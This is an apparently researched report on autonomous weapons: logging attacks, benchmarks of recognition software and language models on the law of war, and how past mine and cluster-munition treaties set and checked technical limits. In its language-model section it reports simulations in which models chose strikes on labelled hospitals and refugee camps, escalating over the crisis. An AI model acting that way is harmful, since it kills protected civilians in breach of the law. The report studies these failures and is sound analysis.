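A log can help investigators find out why an attack went wrong, though it cannot stop the attack. It could record the software version, the limits the operator set, the weapon's route, and the image and score that led it to fire. With these records, an investigator could tell a recognition error from an officer's decision to set a low threshold. Galliott and Scholz want their weapon to produce a log for this purpose. Officers who expect a review may choose their settings more carefully.

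A reusable drone can return with its log, but a loitering munition usually destroys its own memory when it strikes. It could transmit the data before impact, unless its signal is jammed. Storing the mission settings and the approver's name at the launcher is more robust. That record would survive the strike, but it would not include what the camera picked up in the last few seconds. Digital signatures can reveal whether someone has later altered a log, but an army could still refuse to hand it over.

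## How reliably can machines apply the rules of war?

A weapon needs only a clock and a position fix to stay within its time and area limits. To comply with distinction, proportionality and precautions, its software would also have to recognise lawful targets, estimate who else an attack would harm, and notice when the situation changes. Researchers have measured how well software recognises military vehicles, but they have much less data on how well it recognises people. The figures from Ukraine mostly measure whether drones hit their targets, not whether those were the right targets.

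### Recognising vehicles

Image-recognition software learns from examples and performs worse on objects that look different from them. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of camouflage. They trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of uncamouflaged military vehicle and tested it on 303 photographs of vehicles under foliage, netting or multi-spectral camouflage. Its mean average precision was 86.6 on uncamouflaged vehicles and 56.8 on camouflaged ones. This score has a maximum of 100 but is not a percentage of right answers, because it combines correct naming, missed objects and accurate outlines.

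Using generative AI to paint camouflage onto some of the training pictures recovered part of the loss, raising the score to 69.9. Even black bars across the pictures raised it to 62.6, so part of the problem was that the detector had rarely seen a partly hidden vehicle. Training for a known change helps, but an army has to know which change to expect. The test was small and used one detector.

The test included only military vehicles, so it helps show whether software might confuse a Russian T-90 with a German Leopard 2, which could kill friendly troops, but not how often it would mistake a farm truck for either. *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (2026) is more relevant to the error that matters most for civilians. Its software classified aircraft by their movements and radar reflections, and had low accuracy on bombers and airliners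 because they are so alike in both. It had similar trouble with civilian and military helicopters.

Drones also view their targets from above. *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (2026) tested off-the-shelf detectors that search a picture for whatever the user types in. They had been trained largely on photographs taken at ground level, which show the wheels of cars and the fronts of buildings. The best score was 0.53 out of 1 on clean aerial images and 0.12 on densely packed ones. A detector would score 0.12 if it found 12 per cent of the objects and 12 per cent of its detections were correct. A competent manufacturer would retrain such a detector before putting it in a weapon. One detector scored 15 times higher when it chose among only the few kinds of object in the picture, instead of 80. An army can't count on having such a short list, because it doesn't know everything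 that will be in the area.

The evidence on decoys is thinner. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, reports that AI software counters decoys and camouflage that can deceive the human eye. But it also lists camouflaged and fast-moving targets as remaining difficulties. Both may be true, since the software needs constant retraining as the enemy changes its methods. Soldiers can also use camouflage designed to fool the software. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which specially designed patterns on clothing, vehicles or equipment made detectors much less effective.

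A detector with good average accuracy can also be dangerously unreliable in certain conditions, for example nearly always right in sunshine but often wrong in snow. Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Benchmarks* that engineers still look for such patterns by reviewing errors by hand. They propose speeding this up with AI models that connect pictures with words, but those models were trained on few military images.

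### Recognising people the law protects

A surrender is harder to recognise than a tank. DCAF's *The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law* sets out a three-stage legal test. The person must do something that clearly shows he has stopped fighting, the other side must reasonably be able to recognise it in the circumstances, and he must then submit to capture unconditionally.

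The second stage creates an odd incentive to use poor sensors. If a drone's camera is too coarse to show raised hands, its owner could argue that nobody could reasonably have seen the surrender. *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (Sparrow, 2015) links this problem to whether an autonomous weapon is more like a weapon or a platform that carries weapons. A helicopter crew must not ignore a white flag, though nobody expects a shell to detect one. An army can hardly claim that its drone is like a shell if it sends the drone to search for people and choose among them.

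Most people who are wounded, unarmed or surrendering carry no emblem, so, as *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023) points out, software would have to infer their condition from ordinary or infrared video. It would also have to distinguish them from a soldier lying in ambush, who may be just as still and have the same kind of rifle beside him.

Critics of autonomous weapons, quoted in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), expect "great, if not insurmountable, difficulties" in telling lawful from unlawful targets. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) rates such recognition problems as "easy to difficult, but not impossible", though its worked example, finding red crosses on the tents and trucks of a mobile hospital, is at the easy end. Data could settle much of this disagreement, but no public test appears to report how often software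 recognises a real surrender in battle. Researchers could film volunteers acting out surrenders, but they may not move like terrified or injured people.

Direct participation in hostilities is even harder to recognize. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. The Red Cross interprets this to include driving ammunition to a firing position but not making it in a factory. On camera, a truck loaded with crates might look the same whether it is heading to a gun or to a depot far from the front. A person may not be able to tell either, but can ask other units or wait. A weapon's software could be programmed to hold fire in such cases, which would make the weapon safer but much less useful against fighters without uniforms.

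Error rates may also differ between groups of people, for example if the training pictures show few women or few people in local dress. Stop Killer Robots argues that developers can reduce such bias but not eliminate it, and sees this as a reason to ban anti-personnel autonomous weapons.

### When most people are civilians

As with the rocket launchers among trucks, when targets are rare, even an accurate classifier can be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose a town has 1,000 people, 20 of them combatants, and the software correctly classifies 95 per cent of combatants and 95 per cent of civilians. It would flag 68 people as combatants, and 49 of them would be civilians.

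| | Combatants | Civilians | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as combatants | 19 | 49 | 68 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 931 | 932 |

Only 19 of the 68 people it flags are combatants, or 28 per cent. The software is still "95 per cent accurate", because it is right about 950 of the 1,000 people. In general, if *p* is the share of combatants in the area, *s* the share of combatants that the software flags and *f* the share of civilians that it flags:

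```
share of flagged people who are combatants = p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

= 0.02 × 0.95 / (0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.05)

= 0.28
```

For 19 of every 20 flagged people to be combatants, the software could wrongly flag only one of the 980 civilians, so it would need to be about 99.9 per cent accurate on civilians. Software that is 95 per cent accurate would do far better in a trench system with 980 combatants and 20 civilians, where it would flag 931 combatants and one civilian.

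A second classifier with the same accuracy and independent errors would leave 18 combatants and two or three civilians among the targets. But a shovel that looks like a rifle to one camera will often look like a rifle to another, so the real improvement would probably be smaller. There is considerable doubt about a person who has a 28 per cent chance of being a combatant, and Additional Protocol I requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt.

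### Estimating harm and weighing it

Armies already use arithmetic for part of the proportionality assessment. Collateral damage estimation predicts how many civilians a given weapon would kill or injure at a given aim point. Planners first check whether any civilian building is within the weapon's dangerous radius. If so, they may consider a smaller bomb, a different fuse or another aim point. If the building is still within that radius, they estimate how many people are inside from its type, its size and the time of day.

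Suppose that 60 people sleep in an apartment block, that a third of the block is in range, and that the weapon would harm a quarter of the people there. These numbers are invented:

```
expected casualties = 60 × 1/3 × 1/4 = 5
```

If only 20 people are home at midday, the same strike has an expected toll of fewer than two. Software can do this calculation quickly and without arithmetic errors, and can compare dozens of aim points. But its estimate will leave out refugees who moved into the basement last week unless someone adds them, and the method American forces use does not count passers-by whose presence is unknown to the planners.

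To judge whether the attack is lawful, an attacker still has to compare the estimated five casualties with the advantage of destroying, say, a radio relay, and there is no agreed way to weigh one against the other. The law forbids "excessive" harm but does not define "excessive". A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the war crimes prosecutor doubted that a human rights lawyer and an experienced commander would assign the same values to harm and advantage. It also doubted that commanders from different countries would always agree in close cases.

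People struggle with this too, but it is a particular problem for machine learning, because developers need examples with correct answers. If two experts judge the same strike differently, software that perfectly imitates one will contradict the other. Armies often set a number of expected civilian deaths above which a more senior officer must approve the attack. A computer could apply such a threshold consistently, but it would do so even if the threshold were as high as Israel reportedly accepted in Gaza.

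### Language models and humanitarian law

Large language models have learned the rules themselves quite well. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and American military ethics. Average scores ranged from 81 to 95 per cent, compared with about 33 for guessing. In one question, a strike will probably cause 15 civilian casualties and bring a "significant" military advantage. The correct answer is that the attack may proceed only if the harm is not excessive and the unit takes feasible precautions. A model can choose that answer without being able to judge whether 15 casualties would be excessive.

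*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models follow the law when planning an operation. It gave nine models 136 scenarios adapted from real conflicts since 1945. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, complied with 92 per cent of the legal constraints, the other five large models with 76 to 89 per cent, and the three small ones with 31 to 39 per cent. The chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, nevertheless considered current AI too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. Disproportionate force made up 38 per cent of all violations, and attacks on protected sites another 27 per cent. Models that missed more of the legal constraints also broke more of them, so the main cause of violations seems to be failure to notice a rule. Step-by-step reasoning raised compliance by an average of 3.8 percentage points in the five models that supported it.

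The small models are the most relevant to drones, because a jammed drone can't connect to a data centre. Storing a model's numbers less precisely can save memory and time, but it cut one small model's compliance from 31 to 7.5 per cent. Even the most compressed versions took an average of 17 to 20 seconds to produce a plan, well over the researchers' five-second limit for combat.

The grading was imperfect. Military-law experts wrote the checklists, but three of the nine models under test applied them. On 27 sample cases, individual models using the checklist agreed with human experts 89 per cent of the time on average. The 11 per cent disagreement is larger than the 8 per cent of constraints that the best model missed, so small differences between the leading models mean little. The gap between large and small models is too wide for this disagreement to explain.

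*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) reports 90 simulations of a crisis. In each, one model played all six countries for 14 turns, choosing from a menu of 30 actions. Llama 3.1 struck at least one purely civilian target in 67 per cent of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini 2.5 in 17 per cent. The targets had plain labels such as "Refugee Camp" and "Civilian Hospital", so the strikes were not recognition errors.

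The percentages look slightly less alarming given the number of decisions involved. Each country takes three actions per turn, so a simulation has up to 252 actions. Llama chose 3.5 civilian strikes per simulation on average, compared with about 42 if it had picked at random, though a commander who obeyed the law would have chosen none. Half the available actions were strikes, which Drinkall acknowledges may have encouraged aggression, and all three models are now old.

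Drinkall also assigned a casualty figure to each civilian or dual-use target, based on three past attacks, such as 5 for a bridge and 210 for a hospital. The average for the strikes the models chose rose from about 17 in the first four turns to 28 in the last five. This rise suggests that a model that behaves well at the start of a crisis may not keep doing so. It doesn't show that the harm was excessive, because the simulation had no measure of military advantage.

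### Noticing that circumstances have changed

Software can detect some changes by comparing successive images. If it can recognise buses, it can break off an attack when one drives onto the target, provided the bus appears early enough. But many changes that matter legally don't appear on camera, such as a garrison agreeing by radio to surrender or the front moving so that the target no longer has military value.

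*WARBENCH* also tested how models handle missing or conflicting information. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.84 out of 1 for tactical quality with full information, 0.74 when 40 per cent of the information was missing and 0.52 when 60 per cent was missing. It scored 0.48 when conflicting reports replaced 40 per cent of the information. Models tended to follow one version and ignore the other. When details about terrain and nearby civilians were missing, they often relied on comparing troop numbers instead of becoming more cautious or asking for clarification.

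These scores measure tactics, such as timing and choice of targets, rather than compliance with the law, so they are only indirect evidence about precautions. They still suggest a serious weakness, because the first sign that a target has become unlawful will often be a report that contradicts earlier ones. A direct test would change the facts halfway through an attack and record whether the software cancelled it. No such test of a weapon appears to be public.

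### Hit rates in Ukraine

Most performance figures from the war in Ukraine come from people who make, buy or use the weapons. CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. That estimate is based on its interviews, and a hit could mean landing within a "reasonable radius" of the target. Defense One (2026) cites a similar claim from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, which says its guidance module makes a drone four times as likely to hit a target that a person has selected. The improvement is plausible given the amount of jamming, but neither figure comes from a published trial.

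The HX-2, a strike drone from the German company Helsing, shows how much results depend on who is testing and where.

| Setting | Result | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in Germany, Britain and Kenya | "Close to or at 100 percent" | Helsing, quoted by ECCI |
| German test range | 17 hits in 17 launches | Media reports of a secret trial, cited by UNITED24 Media |
| Exercise in Lithuania, 2026 | 15 hits and 2 near misses from 17 drones | Axios, cited by UNITED24 Media |
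| Front line in Ukraine | 5 hits in 14 cases | Ukrainian document obtained by Die Welt, cited by Militarnyi |

The front-line figure is the most realistic but the least certain, because with only 14 cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 13 to 65 per cent. The document attributed the poor result more to unstable video, limited target acquisition and awkward controls than to Russian air defences. According to Kyiv Post, a German defence ministry presentation reported that AI components for guidance and target acquisition were missing, so the result may be weak evidence of how well the AI works. Helsing rejected the critical reports, according to DW.

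These figures measure how often drones hit the targets their operators chose, not how well they distinguish military targets from civilians. A drone that hits a civilian car therefore counts as a success if its operator chose that car by mistake, while one that misses a tank and lands in an empty field counts as a failure. Neither side has published how often its AI-guided drones strike civilians by mistake, or how that rate compares with the rate for drones that people steer all the way to the target.

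### How well do people do?

Soldiers also make deadly mistakes. Friendly fire caused about a quarter of American combat deaths in the 1991 Gulf War, and soldiers in Arkin's survey admitted to deliberate misconduct. But armies don't publish how often their troops mistake civilians for fighters overall, and they often don't know, because nobody visits the site of most strikes to investigate.

People also make mistakes when they work with machines. In March and April 2003, American Patriot batteries in Iraq shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The operators had learned to trust the system and had little time to check its warnings. It classified the Tornado as an incoming anti-radar missile, and the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. A Pentagon advisory board later pointed out that the Patriots had faced nine enemy missiles amid some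 41,000 allied flights. A system that misread only one flight in 10,000 would have produced about four false alarms, nearly half the number of real attacks.

Rejecting a machine's correct output can be just as deadly. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin write in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) that the USS Vincennes's combat system had correctly identified the Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

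Their own experiment is the first direct test of automation bias in a military population. They asked 236 cadets at the US Army's academy at West Point to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shapes of the wings and tail. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to answer, then received advice said to come from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from an earlier survey in nine countries. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets followed it to a wrong answer after first giving a different one 3.9 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the comparison group.

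Those percentages include rounds in which the advice was correct. When it was wrong, cadets had about an 8 per cent chance of following it and the public about 18 per cent, according to the researchers' statistical model. The model adjusts for cadets being better at the task to begin with. Training may explain the difference, but the experiment can't prove this.

The researchers also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, which would be a bigger problem than automation bias. This figure is doubtful. The design would give the cadets about 520 easy rounds with AI advice, and 516 were analysed, so the analysis seems to include rounds in which the advice confirmed a correct first answer. Someone who kept that answer would then count as having rejected the advice.

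To see what the other result could mean for targeting, suppose an officer reviews the 68 people flagged in the town and approves all the correct flags and 8 per cent of the wrong ones. That would leave about four civilians among 23 approved targets. At the public's rate, there would be nine among 28. Human review would remove most of the errors, but even with the more careful reviewers, about one approved target in six would be a civilian. Identifying aircraft in a survey is also much easier than judging strangers from a drone's video, and a cadet's mistake in a survey doesn't kill anyone.

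Another reason real operators may be less careful than the experiment's participants is that the advice in the experiment was often wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with systems that were consistently very accurate. Making a system more accurate can therefore make people less likely to catch its remaining mistakes.

Time pressure could make this worse. The American targeting system Maven reportedly let 20 people match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war, which leaves each person with far more to check. The best-known example of hurried approval comes from early reports that Israeli operators approved Lavender's recommendations within seconds, but Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong and that the strikes reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen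 to accept. If so, slower review alone would not have prevented the errors, because commanders had already decided to tolerate them.

### Which comparisons are fair?

A fair comparison would give people and software the same pictures, the same time and the same option to wait. An autonomous drone should therefore be compared with a remote operator rather than a frightened infantryman. Comparing a machine's score on clear photographs with a soldier's record in battle would be just as unfair.

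The Ukrainian comparison between self-guided and manually flown drones is fairer because both attack similar targets on the same front, but it measures hits, not lawful choices. The language-model tests have no human baseline. Drinkall names this as a task for future research, and *WARBENCH* did not compare the models with officers planning the same operations. It is therefore unknown whether an officer would do better or worse than Claude's 92 per cent.

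Some of the missing data would be easy to collect. An army could show trained operators and its software the same drone footage, including civilians, wounded soldiers and people surrendering, and count both kinds of error. It could then repeat the test while showing operators the software's recommendations, since many armies intend to use the two together. If armies have run such tests, they have not published the results.

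## How have treaties set and checked technical requirements?

Weapons treaties have required technical safeguards since 1907, mostly devices that make a mine harmless after a set time. States found it easier to agree on what such a device should do than on how to check it. One of the best self-destruct bomblets failed about ten times as often in war as its makers claimed. Software is harder to check than a timer because an army can replace it in minutes without visibly changing the weapon.

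### The one-hour rule for sea mines

A contact mine explodes when a ship touches it, whoever owns the ship. Navies first used such mines on a large scale in the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, and some broke loose and drifted down the Chinese coast. According to *Mines*, by the historian Richard Dunley, China, which was neutral, said in 1907 that they had killed five to six hundred civilians. Britain wanted to ban contact mines, but Germany and the United States refused, and the 1907 Hague peace conference adopted technical limits instead.

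The *Hague Convention VIII relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1907) prohibits unanchored mines unless they become harmless within an hour of leaving the user's control. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes must become harmless if they miss. Chatham House's *International Law Applicable to Naval Mines* (2014) explains that an hour gave a fleeing warship time to drop mines in its wake and escape, while limiting the danger to merchant ships. The safeguard therefore restricted navies very little.

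The treaty still had large gaps. States without suitable mines only had to convert their stocks "as soon as possible". The rules applied only if every state in a war had joined, a condition that no war since has met. They also covered only contact mines, so the text does not cover later types that respond to a ship's magnetism or noise.

War broke out seven years later. On 23 August 1914 the British Admiralty complained that German mines on the North Sea trade routes did not become harmless as the treaty required, in a statement reprinted in *The Use of Submarine Mines* (1915). The Admiralty added that Britain had laid none. By October the British prime minister, Herbert Asquith, had ordered minelaying "on a Napoleonic scale". Dunley attributes this to mines being cheap and effective, and to each power expecting its enemies to use them. He also thinks mines offer some deniability. A mine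 that has sunk a ship leaves little evidence of whether its safety device would have worked.

Levie (1972), in *Mine Warfare and International Law*, concluded from both world wars that the 1907 rules were insufficient. But Chatham House considers them binding on all states as customary law.

### Failure rates for landmines

The Convention's amended *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines* (1996) sets numerical limits on failure rates. No more than 10 per cent of anti-personnel mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up that deactivates it, such as a battery that runs down, and no more than one mine in 1,000 may still work after 120 days.

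If an army scatters 10,000 such mines from aircraft, up to 1,000 may remain after 30 days and up to 10 may still work after 120. The two figures also determine how good the back-up must be:

```
share that may fail to self-destruct   = 0.1
share that may work after 120 days     = 0.001
back-up may fail in 0.001 / 0.1        = 1% of the remaining mines
```

In the worst permitted case, the back-up has to disable 990 of the 1,000 remaining mines.

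These rules apply to every anti-personnel mine delivered from a distance. Mines laid by hand need the devices only outside fenced, marked and monitored areas, so an army can choose between a safeguard inside the mine and people who keep civilians away from it. For anti-vehicle mines delivered from a distance, the protocol requires self-destruction or a similar mechanism only "to the extent feasible" and sets no failure rate.

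A state could also postpone compliance for older mines by up to nine years. The Dutch government's treaty database records that Belarus invoked that clause in 2004. The protocol's 107 parties report each year on matters such as the steps they have taken to meet the technical requirements. If one party doubts that another's mines comply, the two must consult. The protocol does not provide inspectors or specify a test method or a required level of statistical confidence.

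The United States wanted an effective way to verify compliance, but the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Amended Mines Protocol* (1998) records that negotiators made "only limited progress" on it. The committee recommended ratification anyway, partly because American forces already followed the rules. It reported that in tests of 32,000 American self-destructing mines, only one missed its set time, by an hour.

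The record from the 1991 Gulf War is less clear. According to POGO's *Lessons Learned Using Landmines in War with Iraq*, the official failure rate of 0.01 per cent implied about 12 duds among the 118,000 mines that American forces used. But GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reported in 2002 that mines and other submunitions had failed more often than expected. The Department of Defense (2004) objected that GAO had confused landmines with other unexploded ordnance. GAO and the department may both be right that the data are poor, since GAO found casualty reports that listed the same object as a mine in one place and a cluster munition in another. The armed services attributed none of their casualties to American mines.

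### No exception for "smart" mines

The 1997 landmine treaty, which states negotiated outside the Convention, took the opposite approach and banned anti-personnel mines whether or not they destroy themselves. At the final talks in Oslo, the United States asked to keep self-destructing mines to protect its anti-tank minefields from enemy soldiers on foot. Its case was reasonable, because most of these mines lasted only four hours. Other delegations refused. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, said the treaty had "no exceptions and no loopholes", according to the Arms Control Association.

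A ban that makes no exception for mines with timers is much easier to check, because nobody needs to test the timer. Any anti-personnel mine in a party's arsenal is a violation, apart from the few that the treaty allows for training. Campaigners can do some of the checking. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) describes the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, run by independent organisations, as the treaty's de facto verification mechanism.

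China, Russia and the United States stayed out of the land mine ban, although all three accepted the weaker protocol. President Clinton declined to sign it but told the Pentagon to develop alternatives so that the country could stop using self-destructing mines by 2003, according to DVIDS's *U.S. Will Not Sign Land Mine Ban*.

### The M85 in Lebanon

A cluster munition is a shell, rocket or bomb that scatters many small explosives, called bomblets. Before states negotiated a treaty on these weapons in 2008, several governments proposed exempting bomblets that could destroy themselves or had a failure rate below 1 per cent. Their main example was the M85, an Israeli bomblet widely considered the most reliable of its kind. Its makers and users claimed that fewer than 1 per cent failed to explode.

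*M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007) reports how often M85 bomblets failed to explode in southern Lebanon, where Israel had used them in 2006. Each shell carried 49 bomblets. At three sites, the researchers could work out how many shells had landed and how many bomblets had failed, which gave failure rates of 9.6, 11.5 and 12.2 per cent.

The sample was biased because clearance teams report only the places where they find duds. The researchers left out shells that had hit the ground without opening properly, which lowered their figures. At one site, this excluded 43 duds from three shells. The conditions also favoured the weapon, with mostly hard ground, good weather and trained gunners who were not under fire.

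A Norwegian test the same year, large by the standards of the field, had a much lower failure rate. Of 9,408 bomblets, 104 failed, or 1.11 per cent. But the test revealed little about the self-destruct mechanism, because the range was flat sand and gravel and the main fuse usually worked on impact. The mechanism was needed only 35 times and worked 26 times, or 74 per cent. Without it, the overall failure rate would have been 1.38 per cent.

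The self-destruct mechanism also could not have worked in most of the duds, because it works only if the bomblet has armed itself during its fall, and 95 of the 104 duds had not fully armed. Damage during ejection, for example, could stop both the main fuse and the back-up. A drone would have a similar weakness if its safety monitor relied on the same camera as its targeting software.

The figures also depended on what counted as a failure. Some makers and governments counted only "hazardous" duds, meaning armed ones, and one claim made on this basis put the M85's failure rate at 0.06 per cent. The Norwegian researchers expected unarmed duds to be stable, but when they put 95 of them in a cement mixer to imitate rough handling, about a fifth exploded. A limit on wrongful attacks by autonomous weapons would raise the same problem, because someone would have to decide whether a drone's attack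 on a civilian car counts as a failure if the drone misses.

### Five criteria for an exemption

The 2008 treaty did not exempt bomblets merely because they could self-destruct, and it did not set a failure rate. Instead, it exempts weapons that meet five criteria together. Its text, which GICHD's *Guide to Cluster Munitions* (2009) reprints, requires that:

- the munition contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions
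- each weighs more than four kilograms
- each can detect and engage a single target object
- each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism
- each has an electronic feature that deactivates it

An inspector could check most of this by taking one shell apart. The limit on numbers helps even when the other safeguards fail. The 2025 reissue of Norwegian People's Aid's *M85* (2007) compares two versions of the American ATACMS missile, one with a single warhead and one with 950 submunitions. If a tenth of the warheads or submunitions failed to explode, 500 missiles of the first version would leave 50 duds, and 500 of the second would leave 47,500.

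The third criterion treats a form of autonomy as a safeguard. Germany's SMArt 155 artillery shell, for example, releases two submunitions that scan the ground beneath them and fire only if they detect an armoured vehicle. The drafters evidently preferred a sensor to scattered bomblets for a weapon that falls over a small area within seconds. But the criterion does not specify how often the sensor must be right, and King and colleagues note that enough live firings to measure its reliability would be prohibitively expensive.

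The argument has continued despite the exemption. In 2024 Lithuania gave notice that it would leave the treaty. Norwegian People's Aid, which clears unexploded weapons, reissued the M85 study in response to claims that newer self-destruct mechanisms had solved the problem of duds. The organisation denies that any submunition can achieve a 1 per cent failure rate in combat. A 1 per cent rate would still have left about 40,000 duds in Lebanon.

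### Why inspecting software is not enough

Past requirements varied enormously in how much work it took to check them, and a limit in software would be harder still.

| Requirement | What an inspector would need |
|---|---|
| An anti-personnel mine gives at least the signal of 8 grams of iron (1996 protocol) | One mine and a metal detector |
| A munition holds fewer than ten submunitions, each over 4 kg (2008 treaty) | One munition and a scale |
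| No more than one mine in 1,000 works after 120 days (1996 protocol) | About 3,000 mines and four months |
| A drone's software does not let it fire outside a set area | The complete software, and assurance that the army will use that version in war |

The hardest thing to confirm is which version of the software a weapon is running. The same drone can attack under remote control or by itself, depending on its program. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, points out that even if an army let inspectors read the program and they found nothing wrong, it could upload a different one soon afterwards. He also expects armed forces to consider such an inspection far too intrusive. Türkiye has already stated for the record that nothing in the agreed elements obliges it to share source code.

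Engineers could make it harder to change a drone's software secretly. A security chip in the drone could block any program without an approved digital signature, or record which version the drone had loaded. But the army that owns the drone could replace the chip or buy a second batch without one, and an inspector who examined the first batch would not know.

Safeguards may also take little effort to change. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2018), Dieter Vanderelst and Alan Winfield found that ethical controllers are easy to repurpose for unethical behaviour.

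Altmann thinks a ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would be the easiest to verify, because inspectors can see bomb bays and weapon mounts. He accepts that it is too late for such a ban, since around 40 countries already have armed drones. Gubrud and Altmann expected states to have difficulty hiding large-scale trials of autonomous weapons. That is less reassuring now that armies can test new software in a war, among thousands of ordinary drone flights.

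### How many trials are enough?

If nobody can rely on an inspection, a state could at least test its own safeguards and show others the results. Suppose a treaty required that a drone's abort function fail no more than once in 1,000 attempts. If the true failure rate were exactly 0.1 per cent, the chance of *n* successes in a row would be 0.999 to the power *n*. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is lower, a tester needs enough trials to bring that chance down to 5 per cent:

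```
0.999^n ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995
```

A useful shortcut is to divide 3 by the permitted failure rate. Each failure during the test raises the number required, as King and colleagues calculate:

| Failures during the test | Trials needed to support 1% | Trials needed to support 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 473 | 4,742 |
| 2 | 628 | 6,294 |

A weapon with a true failure rate of 0.05 per cent, half the permitted rate, has only a 22 per cent chance of getting through the minimum test of 2,995 trials without a failure, so its maker should plan for a longer test. The 32,000 American mines were a large enough sample to support a very low rate. One late mine among them is consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true rate of up to about 0.015 per cent.

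The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble actual use. Three thousand frames from one video of a surrendering soldier are close to a single trial, because software that misreads the first frame will probably misread the rest. The results also apply only to the version tested. If developers retrain a drone's classifier every month, a state that repeated the full test each time would need about 36,000 trials a year. Simulation makes that many trials practical, but they would measure the failure rate in the simulator.

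Results from a large test sample can still mislead when conditions in the field differ. Tests of more than 9,000 M85 bomblets gave a fairly precise failure rate for Norway's own stock on flat gravel, but that rate was misleading for Lebanon. For a drone, smoke, an unfamiliar uniform or an enemy who has studied the software might be the equivalent of soft ground.

### What a proof covers

Formal verification avoids the problem of testing only a sample of cases, because a proof covers every case within a mathematical description of the program. Engineers could prove, for instance, that the program never sends a firing command when its calculated position is outside the permitted area, which test flights could not establish for every possible position.

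The proof would still depend on correct inputs, which jamming or an operator's typing error could corrupt. It would also assume that the processor works as its designers described and that no other circuit can set off the warhead.

Engineers also need to state the requirement exactly. They can define an area by its coordinates, but nobody has an exact description of a surrendering person in terms of pixels. Engineers could prove that a drone holds fire whenever its classifier scores "surrendering" above 0.2, but the proof would cover only the score, and a surrendering soldier would still depend on the classifier to recognise his surrender.

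One advantage of proofs for a treaty is that a computer can check them once they are finished, so another government would not have to trust the engineers who wrote them. That government would still need access to the program, or both sides would have to trust a neutral laboratory with it. The laboratory could publish a digital fingerprint of the approved version, but someone would have to compare that fingerprint with the software on the drones that flew.

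### Exchanging legal reviews

Article 36 requires its parties to review new weapons but not to publish the results. Governments could exchange the results voluntarily, much as parties to the mines protocol report on their technical measures. India has suggested a forum where states compare how they apply the agreed elements, and the exchange could take place there.

Details of the test method would be more useful than a statement that a weapon had passed. A government could publish the number of trials, the weather and terrain, what counted as a failure, and which software changes lead to a new review. It could withhold the program and the images. Norway published enough about its M85 test for King and colleagues to discover that the self-destruct mechanism had rarely operated. Britain, by contrast, combined a test result of 2.3 per cent with earlier data of 0.74 per cent and reported 1.9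 per cent. Readers needed the separate figures to see how much the reported result depended on the test.

A voluntary exchange is unlikely to expose a state that wants to cheat, because each state would choose what to share. But the exchange could help a government with few engineers ask a manufacturer better questions before buying a weapon.

### Sealed records of each attack

In 2013, Gubrud and Altmann proposed checking attacks afterwards instead of inspecting software beforehand. Their scheme was for a treaty requiring a person to select each target and order each attack. For every attack, the army would keep a record of what the operator saw, the commands, and the identities of the operator and the responsible commander, along with a video of the operator's hands on the controls.

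The army would keep the record, so it would not have to reveal its tactics during the war. But a device at the control station would immediately compute a "hash" of the record, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one bit, and store the code with the time of the command. Gubrud and Altmann call this device a "glass box" because its design would be public. A second glass box on the weapon would record when the weapon fired. International inspectors would regularly collect the codes, but nobody could reconstruct the records from them.

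Suppose a drone then hits a market, and its owner says an operator had targeted a military truck there. Months later, the inspectors could ask for the record, compute its hash and compare it with the hash they already hold. If the two differ, someone has changed the record. If the station logged the command after the drone fired, the command cannot have caused the shot.

In his 2024 version, Altmann adds that inspectors could choose attacks to investigate at random or because they look suspicious, for example if a swarm split into more groups than the available operators could plausibly control. He considers the cost negligible because armies already record their remote-controlled attacks and hashing software is widely used.

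The seal would prove only that nobody had changed the record since the device sealed it. An army could stage the video, or use unregistered drones without a glass box. An operator who approved every suggestion in two seconds would still produce a valid record, although the video could reveal the haste. A drone that destroys itself in the attack would have to send its data to the control station first, which jamming could prevent. Altmann acknowledges that researchers still need to study cheating systematically, work out rules for weapons that destroy themselves, and test the devices.

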